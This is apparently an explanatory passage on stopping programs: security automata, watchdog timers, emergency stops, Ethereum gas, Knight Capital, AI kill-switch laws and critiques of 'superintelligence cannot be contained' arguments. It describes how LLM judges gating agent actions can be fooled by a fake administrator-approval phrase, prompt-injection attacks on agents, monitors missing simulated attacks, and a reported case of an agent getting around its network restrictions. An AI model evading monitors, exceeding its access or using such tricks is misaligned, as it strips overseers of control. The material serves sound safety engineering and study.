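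Ramadge and Wonham rule out such solutions with a separate requirement that the system be *nonblocking*, which means that every run can still be extended to a completed task. This supervisor fails the requirement if the task is to pump one batch. Even in a nonblocking system, the task is only guaranteed to remain possible, so the pump could still switch between RUN and ALARM forever.

A better rule is that RUN must never come directly after ALARM. The restart command is controllable, so a monitor can halt the controller when it attempts that command. Every run now ends within three inputs. This has the same effect as the earlier repair that sent ALARM to STOPPED on *ok*, but nobody has to change the controller or find the cycle in its table.

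### Adding a deadline

The monitor can use a deadline for a program whose bad cycles nobody has found. It can enforce "by time T, the program has finished or the monitor has halted it", which is a safety property, on any program it can stop. It can't enforce "the program eventually finishes", which is a liveness property.

If the limit is ten transitions, the security automaton has eleven states, numbered 0 to 10. Each transition of the pump controller moves the automaton up one state, and state 10 allows no further transitions. If the sensor alternates between *ok* and *fault*, the monitor halts the controller after its tenth transition, when it reaches ALARM for the fifth time. The monitor only counts transitions, so it would work the same way on a controller with a million lines of code. Pérez-Acle proved that predicting whether a program will misbehave before the deadline can take about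 as long as running it, but the monitor doesn't make that prediction.

To enforce a deadline in seconds, the monitor needs its own timer and the power to interrupt the program at any moment. A monitor that acts only when the program attempts something can refuse every action after time T, but a program that loops without attempting any action could still keep the processor busy forever. With the timer and interrupts, the monitor could also enforce the rule about requests and deliveries by stopping the system in time, after the third tick, though nobody would receive the delivery.

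The deadline guarantees only that the program is no longer running. If the pump was filling a tank, the tank may be half full. The deadline may also halt a program that would have finished a moment later, and no fixed deadline avoids this for programs like the earlier Choice. A longer deadline interrupts fewer good runs but gives a faulty program more time to do damage, so the right length depends on the task and the danger. Halting the controller may not turn off the motor, so the monitor must be part of a stop that leaves the whole machine in a safe state.

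### What the rule and the check need

A monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule describes the harm in terms of actions the monitor can detect. Schneider notes that a program may have many ways of sending a message, some of them obscure, and that the definition of "send" must include them all. For instance, a program might copy the secret into a shared folder that another program uploads every night. If the automaton counts this as "any other action", the monitor will allow it and the secret will leak, even though the monitor has applied the rule correctly. The program must also be unable to change the monitor's record of the current state, because otherwise it could switch READ back to UNREAD and send anything.

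Each check must also finish. The rule "never send anyone a program that runs forever" is a safety property, because a single message can break it and nothing later can undo the breach. But no monitor can enforce this rule exactly, because it would have to decide whether each attached program halts. It could enforce a stricter rule, such as "send only programs whose loops are all counted", which it can check from each program's text.

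Even a check that should always finish may crash or take too long, so the designer has to decide what happens when it does. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes checks on the actions of AI agents that let an action through if the check itself fails with an error, so that a bug in the checker doesn't block harmless actions. For a supervisory stop, this is the wrong default, because anything that can crash the check can also get past it. If the monitor refuses the action instead, a crash may interrupt useful work, but it can't cause a breach of a safety property.

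### Gates in front of AI agents

An AI agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to do things such as send an email or transfer money. Many of these actions are irreversible. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses a deterministic gate that examines each call before it runs and can allow, block or replace it. The gate must never alter a run that complies with its rules. Ray proved that, if the gate gets correct answers to the questions its rules depend on, it can enforce exactly those satisfiable safety properties for which an algorithm can decide whether the actions so far are still acceptable.

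The gate can enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient. If the limit is 100, it allows transfers of 60 and 30 to the same person, blocks a further 20, and would still allow 10. It can't enforce a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, because it must allow or block each payment before it is clear whether a confirmation will come. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never follow, and if it blocks the payment, it may interrupt a run that would have complied. An edit automaton avoids this choice by holding the payment back, but Ray's gate can't do that.

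The halting problem also limits analysis of the rules themselves. A set of rules that can never block anything is useless, so an engineer might want a tool that detects such sets. Ray showed that no tool can do this for every set of rules with two counters that the rules can raise, lower and test for zero. The proof reduces the halting problem for Minsky's two-counter machines to this question. The question is decidable in polynomial memory for a restricted class of rules whose counters only go up, which includes spending limits. The gate can easily apply either kind of rule to one action at a time.

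Other rules depend on meaning, such as "never email personal data to someone who isn't on the approved list". The gate needs a judge, often another language model, to recognise personal data, and the judge can make mistakes. Ray added a short phrase to the judges' input suggesting that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, this raised the share of violations missed by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

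Many gates for agents refuse an action instead of halting the agent. *Sapien* (2026), for example, describes a system that reports each refusal to the agent so that the agent can correct itself. This preserves more useful work than halting does, but some rules require a halt. If a rule limits the number of steps, reporting a refusal isn't enough once the program reaches the limit, because any further step would break the rule.

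Refusing an action without halting the agent also lets a misbehaving agent try again. Suppose that a judge misses 5% of violations, independently, and that an agent attempts 20 of them. If the gate only refuses, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the monitor halts the agent at the first violation it detects, the chance is 5%, because a violation gets through only if the judge misses the first one.

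Ray's experiments with a small language model show that refusals can change what an agent does next. Without a gate, attacks hidden in the agent's tasks succeeded in 45 of 949 runs. With the stricter of two gates, they succeeded in 4, but this gate blocked 78% of calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without this gate, and 5 succeeded only with it.

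False alarms do more harm when a monitor halts the program. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, a monitor that halts at the first alarm will cut short about 39% of harmless tasks that take 50 actions each. A gate that only refuses actions would block 1% of the harmless ones and let the agent try another way.

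## How are stops built that do not depend on the program?

Ordinary computers already have a separate timer and a way to interrupt any program. A monitor can use these to enforce a deadline measured in seconds without analyzing the program.

### Taking the processor back

While a processor works through a program's loop, it isn't running the operating system, so the operating system can't step in by itself. A hardware timer solves this:

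1. The operating system sets the timer to, say, ten milliseconds and stores the address of the code that should run when the time is up.
2. The processor switches to a restricted mode and starts the program.
3. The timer counts down on its own circuit while the program runs.
4. At zero, the timer sends the processor an electrical signal called an *interrupt*. The processor saves its place in the program, leaves the restricted mode and jumps to the stored address.
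5. The operating system now has the processor and can resume the program later, or never.

In restricted mode, a program can't turn off interrupts or change the stored address. Kernel code can, so a faulty driver that turns interrupts off and then loops can freeze a processor core.

An operator of a Linux machine can end a program permanently by sending one of two signals. SIGTERM is a request, so the program can run its own clean-up code before stopping, or ignore it and keep running. After SIGKILL, none of the program's code runs again, and the kernel takes back the program's memory, closes its files and removes it. A shutdown routine with an endless queue to process can therefore keep the program running after SIGTERM but not after SIGKILL.

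Even SIGKILL may achieve less than the operator wanted. A process that is waiting inside the kernel for a broken disk may not end until the wait ends. Other processes that the program started usually keep running, although Linux can kill a whole group of processes at once, including any that its members try to start during the kill. If the program had switched on a motor, the motor keeps turning, because the kernel ends the process without sending the motor a command.

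### Watchdog timers

An operating system can hang too, and many small controllers don't have one. A *watchdog timer* is a counter that resets the processor when it reaches zero. A working program regularly sends a signal that restarts the count, so the counter reaches zero only if the signal doesn't arrive in time.

The signal has to come from the right place. Here is a bad version for the pump, based on the earlier example with the blocked pipe:

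```
every 20 milliseconds, by timer interrupt:
    send the watchdog signal

main loop:
    wait until the flow meter has counted one batch
    if the pressure reading is above 8:
        call Shutdown
```

When the pipe blocks, the main loop waits forever, but the timer interrupt still works and keeps sending the signal. The watchdog never resets anything. In a better version, the signal depends on the main loop:

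```
every 20 milliseconds, by timer interrupt:
    if finished = yes:
        send the watchdog signal
        finished = no

main loop:
    if the flow meter has counted a batch: record it
    if the pressure reading is above 8:
        call Shutdown
    finished = yes
```

The loop no longer waits for the meter, so a normal round takes only a few milliseconds. If the loop hangs anywhere, `finished` stays at "no" and the signals stop. A controller with several tasks can keep a flag for each task and send the signal only when all the flags are set.

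A fault might also trap the program in a short loop that contains the signal command. A plain watchdog would accept those signals. A *windowed* watchdog also resets the processor if a signal comes too early, for instance less than 10 milliseconds after the previous one.

A reset restarts the program, which may immediately hit the same fault. For a dangerous machine, designers can have the watchdog also cut power to the motor and keep it off until a person has checked the machine.

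### Emergency stops

An emergency stop button can work without any software. In a common design, a current flows through the button and holds the motor's power switch closed against a spring. Pressing the button interrupts the current, and the spring opens the switch. A broken wire has the same effect, so it stops the machine instead of disabling the button. The switch contacts can still weld together, so designers often put two switches in series and check that both open.

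The international standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories:

| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power to the moving parts goes off immediately | A pump motor coasts to rest |
| 1 | The machine uses power to stop, and then the power goes off | A heavy drum brakes electrically |
| 2 | The machine uses power to stop, and the power stays on | A robot arm holds its position |

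An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on the machine's risks. A category 1 stop can halt a heavy drum much faster than a category 0 stop, but it relies on the braking electronics. Designers can add a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay even if the brake has failed. Releasing the button must not restart the machine.

### How long a fault can act

Suppose the pump has the better watchdog program, and the watchdog opens the motor's power switch if it receives no signal for 50 milliseconds. In the worst case, the main loop sets `finished` to "yes" just after an interrupt and then hangs, so the next interrupt sends one last signal.

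| Stage | Longest duration | Time since the main loop hung |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the last signal | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Watchdog timeout | 50 ms | 70 ms |
| Power switch opens | 30 ms | 100 ms |
| Motor coasts to rest | 400 ms | 500 ms |

The fault can therefore act for up to half a second. If the pump moves 10 litres a second, it delivers 1 litre before the power goes off and, if the motor slows evenly, another 2 litres afterwards. The tank needs room for those 3 litres.

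If the pipe would burst 300 milliseconds after the loop hangs, this stop is too slow. Shortening the timeout hardly helps, because the timeout must stay longer than the 20 milliseconds between healthy signals. A brake that stops the motor in 100 milliseconds would reduce the total to 200 milliseconds.

These figures apply only to faults that interrupt the signal. If the program sends the motor wrong commands but finishes each round on time, the watchdog does nothing, and the fault continues until another check or a person stops it.

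### How independent stops fail

A stop can fail along with the program if they rely on the same parts. Some watchdogs count the ticks of the processor's clock, so if that clock fails, the program and the watchdog freeze together. A separate watchdog chip with its own clock avoids this, but a voltage surge in a shared power supply could still destroy both chips. A shared supply is also dangerous if the stop needs power to act. For example, if a motor has to close a valve, a power cut can disable the controller and the stop while the valve is open. A spring that closes the valve when the power fails prevents this.

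Other stops work but never receive the command. Someone may have set a pressure switch to 80 instead of 8, or the emergency button may be on the wrong side of the machine. Because a stop does nothing on an ordinary day, nobody notices the problem until an emergency or a test. If a switch breaks the day after its annual test, the machine may run without protection for almost a year.

Stopping may itself cause harm. Cutting the power to a lifting magnet drops the load. A nuclear reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, so its cooling has to continue. Each system has a different *safe state*, the condition in which the whole system does no harm after the program has stopped. The magnet may need a battery to hold the load until a crane has lowered it, and the reactor needs a second source of cooling. Switching off the flight controls of an aircraft in flight cannot bring it to a safe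 state, so engineers install duplicate controls that take over.

### Gas on Ethereum

When a program's effects are only entries in a computer's records, it is possible to undo them after the stop. Ethereum uses this approach. It is a public blockchain, a shared ledger that thousands of computers keep identical by all running the same programs. Anyone can add a program, and an endless loop would tie up every one of those computers. Ethereum's designers didn't try to screen out such loops. They made users pay for each instruction in units called *gas*:

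1. The sender of a transaction sets a limit on the gas it may use, and must have enough money to pay for all of it.
2. The network's software deducts a fixed charge, then the cost of each instruction before running it. At the end of 2025, the fixed charge was 21,000 units. Adding two numbers cost 3, and storing a value in an empty slot of the ledger usually cost 22,100.
3. If the program finishes, the sender doesn't pay for the unused gas.
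4. If the remaining gas can't cover the next instruction, the program halts. The software reverses everything the program did to the ledger, but the sender still pays for the gas.

Suppose a program loops forever and each round costs 100 units of gas. With a limit of 100,000 units, it has 79,000 left after the fixed charge of 21,000, so it halts after 790 rounds. The remaining gas is a ranking function for every program on the network, because every instruction that does not end the program costs at least one unit.

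Reversal matters because the gas may run out at any point. A program might move 50 coins from Alice to Bob by subtracting 50 from Alice's balance and then adding 50 to Bob's. If it halted between the two steps and the software did not reverse the subtraction, the coins would vanish. With reversal, Alice still has them. She still pays the fee, because otherwise people could make the whole network do useless work for free.

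Programmers can still get this wrong when one program calls another. If the second program runs out of gas, the software reverses only what the second program did, and the first may have enough gas left to continue. If the first program doesn't check whether the call succeeded, it could record a payment that never took place.

The effects can be reversed here because they are all in the ledger. Software cannot return the pumped water to its source or make someone forget an email, so a program with effects like these has to be stopped before it does harm.

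### Knight Capital

Trades on a stock exchange are also hard to undo. On 1 August 2012, a program at the American broker Knight Capital made millions of unwanted trades in about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains what went wrong. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

The program was a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained an old function, Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was filled.

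In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace an old function, Power Peg, and reused the flag that had once activated it. A technician forgot to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. On 1 August, orders with that flag started Power Peg on that server, which kept sending orders to the market no matter how many shares it had already traded.

From 212 customer orders, the router produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of stock it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of stock short. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

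Several things delayed the stop:

- From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
- The router had no check that compared the orders going out with those coming in. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were full, but it didn't pass this on to the router.
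- The unwanted trades piled up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but exceeding the limit didn't block any orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the opening. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, didn't show the limits and lagged behind when trading was heavy.
- Technicians tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers as well.
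- Knight had no clear rule about when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, which took effect when the strategies exceeded profit-and-loss limits. A similar limit on the router would not have required anyone to understand Power Peg. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under its market access rule. The rule requires brokers to have controls that prevent erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits.

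### Legal requirements for a stop

Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 on algorithmic trading requires investment firms to have a kill function. A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it uses. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.

Cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades, and it wouldn't have been enough at Knight, where the router kept sending new orders. Article 15 also requires a limit on how many times a strategy can run automatically. When a strategy reaches the limit, the system must switch itself off and stay off until a designated staff member turns it back on. Article 16 requires monitoring systems to raise alerts within five seconds.

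The EU's AI Act has a more general rule for high-risk AI systems, which include many that screen job applicants or help to run the water supply. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene, or can bring them to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The article sets no time limit, and it requires only what is appropriate and proportionate in each case.

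Article 14 did not yet apply in December 2026. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments that came into force in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those in recruitment. For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). AI in machinery is an exception and will have to meet requirements under the EU's Machinery Regulation instead, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

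Members of the US Congress from both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* says the bill would make developers throttle, suspend or shut down AI systems that could cause catastrophic damage. The bill had stalled by September, according to The Indian Express's *What is a kill switch* (2026). That month, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a panel of experts to consider a similar requirement for the state.

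### Stopping agents on many machines

The parts of an AI agent are often on different machines. One computer may run the agent's outer loop, called the harness, while a data centre elsewhere runs the model and other companies' servers carry out the agent's requests. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* points out that stopping the harness may not cancel a payment the agent has already sent. It also reports advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that an emergency stop may need to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model.

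Stopping copies one at a time may not work either. Suppose 1,000 copies are running, an operator can stop 500 a minute, and each remaining copy then starts another. After every minute there are 1,000 again. The operator has to take away something that all the copies need before stopping them.

OpenAI chose access to the model. In November 2026 it announced Control Room, which covers its research systems. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

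1. Each research job gets an identification number from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitoring system has ordered the job to stop, Control Room refuses permission, and the engine produces no more output for it.

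OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because its researchers' code is scattered and changes often, while the engines have far fewer routes to protect. One order covers every engine the job uses, so copies that share the job's number lose access together.

OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a maximum of 35 seconds between the decision to stop a job and the end of its output. The delay comes from a cache, which stores recent answers so that the system can handle the volume of requests. If Control Room itself fails, the engines reject all requests. A job can run only while permission continues, just as the pump can run only while current holds its power switch closed. An outage therefore also interrupts every harmless job.

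CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a job's other processes may keep running without the model. A script the model wrote earlier could therefore still do damage. Control Room also can't stop a copy of a model on a computer that never requests permission from it. OpenAI has not published independent tests of the system.

The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order, and detecting the problem may take much longer. In September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, one of the company's agents got around its network restrictions. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped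 it by hand.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI also requires its staff to pause the activity behind an alert unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. If they used the full 30 minutes after an alert like the one in September, the agent could act for about 46 minutes, even with Control Room working. Knight's router lost $460 million in about the same time. OpenAI says it wants shutdowns for severe problems to become fully automatic.

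An automatic shutdown also depends on the monitor that triggers it. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring for a risk report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, by running 40 simulated attacks ten times each. The monitoring missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only 8 of the 40 all ten times.

Other stops cut off different resources. A product from Salesforce's MuleSoft blocks the credentials an agent uses to reach other services. An operator can apply the block to a single request, one agent or a whole company account. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips run only with a valid licence. Withdrawing the licence would stop any program on the chip, but the think tank says countries would have to coordinate to put the mechanism into all cutting-edge chips.

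If an agent loses one model, its harness may be able to switch to another. In *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen estimates that a harness needs only 20 to 30 lines of code and could be anywhere on the internet. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. This conclusion applies to an agent that is in an unknown location and can always find another model. In the same article, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND says stopping AI in a single building or data centre could be as simple as cutting the power or the internet connection.

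In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, specialists recommend that a company keep a list of its AI agents and give each one its own identity and limited permissions. The company can then withdraw one agent's access without stopping the others. If that agent does work that can't wait, such as answering emergency calls, the company also needs people or another system ready to take over.

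## Does undecidability show that advanced AI cannot be contained?

Some researchers think the halting problem settles whether people could keep a very capable AI system under control. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known argument. It concludes that it is impossible in principle to totally contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted people.

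Haider similarly claims that the halting problem, Gödel's incompleteness theorem and related results together prove AI containment impossible. But Haider is writing about complete control, which includes being able to predict everything the system does, and containment requires much less. For example, a locked box can contain a die even though nobody can predict how the die will land.

### The argument in four steps

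Alfonseca and colleagues model a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. They call the machine *containable* if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and otherwise lets it act. The strategy consists of two programs:

```
program Harm(R, D):
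    if R would harm people on input D: answer "yes"
    else: answer "no"

program Control(R, D):
    if Harm(R, D) = "yes": block R
    else: let R run on D
```

They then describe a program that runs a Turing machine T on an input I and harms people if T halts. This is RunThenOpen with a different last line. A version of Harm that was always right could therefore decide halting, which no program can do.

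The whole argument has four steps:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. To contain R is to let it run exactly when Harm answers "no" | Definition |
| 2. No program computes Harm correctly for every R and D | Theorem |
| 3. A superintelligent program can simulate any Turing machine, and its input can be anything that a Turing machine can process | Assumption |
| 4. No algorithm solves the containment problem | Corollary, which depends on the other three |

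The proof of step 2 is correct, and it makes the controller's task easier than it would be in reality. It treats harm as an explicit operation in R's programming language, but in reality people would first have to agree on what counts as harm. The serious objections are to steps 1 and 3.

### Step 1: does control need a perfect verdict in advance?

Step 1 requires Control to reach its verdict before R runs and never to block a harmless program. Without the second requirement, Control can solve the problem by using a sound checker and blocking everything the checker doesn't approve.

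Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate answers have brought progress on other undecidable problems. For containment, they say, the error rate can at best be made arbitrarily small, but never zero. However, a checker can err by approving a harmful program or by refusing a harmless one, and only the first error is dangerous. Step 2 implies that any checker that always answers yes or no makes some errors, but all of them can be refusals of harmless programs.

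Iyad Rahwan, a co-author of the paper, raises a related problem in the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. He says that people might not know whether the containment algorithm was still analysing the threat or had already stopped to contain the AI, which would make the algorithm unusable. A deadline solves this. Control could give Harm an hour and block R if there was no answer by then. This would block some harmless programs, but the operators would never wait longer than that. Pérez-Acle, whose theorems about gatekeepers use the same reduction, explicitly does not claim that gatekeeping is hopeless.

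The other requirement, a verdict before the run, is also optional. As with RunThenOpen, a monitor can let the program run T and block the harmful command if it ever comes, so step 4 doesn't follow for this kind of control. Alfonseca and colleagues list "tripwires", which automatically shut down an AI if it becomes too dangerous, among the methods that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has discussed. But their Control program decides only before the run, so the theorem doesn't cover tripwires.

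The monitor can only stop harm that takes the form of an operation it can recognise. If the harm comes from a series of ordinary actions, such as emails that gradually talk someone into opening the valve, the monitor has to predict what each email will lead to. Undecidability can be an obstacle again in special cases, as it was for the rule against sending anyone a program that runs forever. More often the monitor lacks the information it needs, and a perfect halting decider wouldn't supply it.

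### Step 3: must a superintelligence run arbitrary programs?

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published a reply soon after the paper appeared. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that engineers don't need a procedure that works for every program, because they are interested in particular programs. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

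The busy beaver problem is undecidable, but individual cases of it can still be solved. Alfonseca and colleagues instead use it to illustrate how hard containment would be. They think it reasonable to assume that checking a superintelligent machine for harm is harder than checking whether a small Turing machine is a busy beaver. About 40 five-state machines were still unresolved when they wrote, and the 2024 proof settled all of them.

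CSER also says that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. This is too optimistic as a guide to what people can prove. The Collatz loop is a few lines long and wasn't designed to resist analysis, yet nobody has proved that it always halts.

Alfonseca and colleagues answer step 3, the point about particular programs, by arguing that if a superintelligence can run any program as a subroutine, checking this one system seems to require checking all programs. CSER replies that engineers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing which ones they carry out.

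There is also a gap in the argument here. Being able to simulate every Turing machine is not enough to make a system's harmfulness undecidable. Compare two programs:

```
program Calculator(T, I):
    run T on I, with all visible actions blocked
    display the result

program Servant(T, I):
    run T on I, with all visible actions blocked
    open the valve
```

Calculator and Servant can both simulate any Turing machine on any input. Calculator never opens the valve, which is obvious from its code. No algorithm can decide which inputs make Servant open the valve. Step 3 is true of both programs, so step 4 follows only if we also assume that the superintelligence behaves like Servant on some of its inputs.

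That assumption is realistic for many AI agents. A user can tell a coding agent to run a program and delete some files when the program finishes. If the agent obeys every instruction of this form, no algorithm can predict in every case whether it will delete the files. A monitor can still block the deletion, and a time limit on each program the agent runs would make the question decidable.

Alfonseca and colleagues reject such restrictions. They say that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change rule those restrictions out. They don't prove the second claim, and it is doubtful for a step limit. A system that must stop after 2^64 steps can't simulate every Turing machine to the end, so step 3 is false for that system. But at a billion steps a second, it would take more than 580 years to reach the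 limit, so the limit wouldn't interfere with work on an epidemic.

The limit makes harm decidable but does not make it practical to check. CSER accepts that the consequences of a complex program can be unpredictable in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk.

### Does Rice's theorem apply to containment?

Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that people might not be able to tell when a superintelligence had arrived. They state the theorem too broadly, as if it also covered properties of a machine's description, such as having ten states.

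Fox (2024) bases an objection on this point in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. Fox calls a property *semantic* if it depends only on the function a machine computes, and *syntactic* otherwise. Rice's theorem applies only to semantic properties.

Fox then defines a *contained machine* as one that meets two conditions:

- Its output never reveals classified information, meaning information that would harm humanity if it got out.
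- The way it computes that output doesn't reveal any either.

Because of the second condition, containment is syntactic. Suppose M is contained. Another machine, N, writes a secret on its tape, erases it, and then does exactly what M does. The two machines compute the same function, but anyone watching N's memory can read the secret, so N is not contained. Rice's theorem therefore can't show that containment is undecidable.

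Fox makes a similar argument about intelligence, conjecturing that it depends partly on speed. People would probably have thought ChatGPT less intelligent if it had given the same answers but taken a year over each one. A slow machine and a fast one can compute the same function, so on this view intelligence is syntactic too.

This shows that one proof doesn't apply, but the properties may still be undecidable. Fox accepts that some syntactic properties are undecidable. One example, given earlier, is whether a program ever reaches line 40.

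The direct reduction shows that containment in Fox's sense is undecidable. A program that runs M on w and then prints a secret is contained exactly when M runs forever, provided that the simulation reveals no secret. Limiting the running time to some multiple of the input doesn't make containment decidable. The earlier program Late takes about n steps on input n, yet no algorithm can decide for every M and w whether Late ever opens the valve. Step 2 therefore holds despite Fox's objection, because Alfonseca and colleagues prove it directly from the halting problem and not from Rice's theorem.

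Fox also argues that, in practice, developers don't have to judge an arbitrary machine, because they decide what goes into the ones they build. But Fox adds that people understand modern deep-learning systems so poorly that future ones might as well have come from outer space. If so, dealing only with particular programs helps engineers less than CSER suggests.

### Guarantees for every finite machine

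More recent papers try to extend the impossibility result to systems that seem to escape it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) considers finite computers, systems that rewrite themselves, and chains of AI supervisors. The systems are "general" in that they can carry out any computation and change their own programs without restriction.

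The part about finite computers is a reply to the proposal by Melo and colleagues to build AI only from finite systems that always halt. It relies on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A *finite structure* is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as a group of computers and the relation "is connected to". First-order logic can describe such a structure with statements about all objects ("every computer is connected to another") or about some object ("there is a computer with no connections"). Trakhtenbrot's theorem is that no algorithm can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure and no others.

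The proof turns a question about halting into a question about finite structures:

1. For any Turing machine M, write a sentence that describes a complete run. It mentions a grid of times and tape squares, the symbols on the tape at the start, the rule for each step, and a time at which M halts.
2. If M halts, its run fits on a finite grid, so the sentence is true in some finite structure. If M runs forever, the sentence is false in all of them.
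3. The opposite sentence is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when M runs forever. An algorithm that listed all such sentences would confirm every case of running forever, which is impossible.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that undecidability remains a problem even when machines are finite. An algorithm can decide whether a safety requirement holds in any one finite structure, but no algorithm can decide, for every requirement, whether it holds in all finite structures.

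A supervisor rarely needs a guarantee that covers all finite structures, which include computers with more memory than the universe has atoms. Someone responsible for a data centre needs a guarantee for that data centre, or at most for every system up to a certain size. There are finitely many such systems, so the question is decidable again.

The time needed to check them all is a much bigger obstacle. Ten objects and one relation between pairs of them already allow 2^100 possible structures, and checking them at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. Gumbau Mezquita also discusses this difficulty, which matters more for real systems than Trakhtenbrot's theorem does.

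Gumbau Mezquita wants the wider guarantee because a system that modifies itself might turn into any finite configuration. But rewriting a program doesn't add memory to the computer it runs on. To get more memory, the system has to acquire hardware or access to another machine, and a supervisor can block that or respond with a new check.

The theorem also does not prevent a single proof from covering machines of every size. The repaired countdown halts whether its register has 8 bits or 8 million, and the same ranking function proves it in each case.

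### Systems that rewrite themselves

Suppose an AI system passes a safety check and then changes its own program. Gumbau Mezquita models this with an *update rule*, a computable procedure that turns the text of each version into the text of the next. Gumbau Mezquita claims that no algorithm can determine from a version known to be safe whether the next one will be safe, and concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

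The theorem behind this claim is weaker than the claim itself. It shows that, for update rules that meet certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update keeps a safe program safe or an unsafe one unsafe. This includes programs whose current status nobody knows.

In one of the paper's own examples, the property is "halts on every input", and the update rule keeps the program's answer to input 0 but makes it run forever on every other input. If the current version is known to halt on every input, the next version doesn't. An algorithm that always answers "the property will be lost" is therefore right about every version known to have the property, although the paper claims that no such algorithm exists. The undecidable part is whether the current version has the property.

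The claim is true for some other update rules. Suppose version 1 displays the text of a machine M and an input w and then halts, while version 2 runs M on w and then opens the valve. Version 1 is safe. Version 2 is safe exactly when M runs forever on w, so no algorithm can predict for every M and w whether version 2 is safe.

Even so, the conclusion about lasting certificates doesn't follow. Suppose version 1 prints 1 and halts, version 2 prints 2 and halts, and so on, with the update rule changing only the number. The system's behaviour keeps changing, but a one-line proof shows that no version opens the valve.

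A supervisor can keep the old version running until the new one has passed its check. If the new version instead starts at once and the check takes an hour, the system runs unchecked for that hour. Gumbau Mezquita describes several such arrangements, including halting the system after each change, requiring it to supply a proof before it acts, and permitting only a fixed set of changes. Each makes the system somewhat slower or less flexible.

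Repeated tests don't give the same assurance as a proof. Gumbau Mezquita constructs a series of versions of a program in which version t behaves correctly on inputs 0 to t and misbehaves on every later input. If the tester tries only inputs 0 to t on version t, every version passes despite being unsafe.

A monitor outside the system doesn't need a new proof after each update. If it blocks every command to open the valve, it will block those commands from all future versions, as long as no update can alter the monitor or give the system another way to open the valve.

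### Supervisors that need supervisors

An operator could also ask a second AI system to check the first. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this leads to an endless chain. To check a general AI fully, the second system must be just as general. It will then also rewrite itself, so a third has to check the second, and so on, and the last system the operator adds is always unchecked.

This argument assumes that a less general supervisor can always be fooled. The supporting proof concerns supervisors that check a system's behaviour only on a limited set of inputs fixed in advance. For any such supervisor, some update makes the system misbehave on an input outside that set, and the supervisor doesn't detect it.

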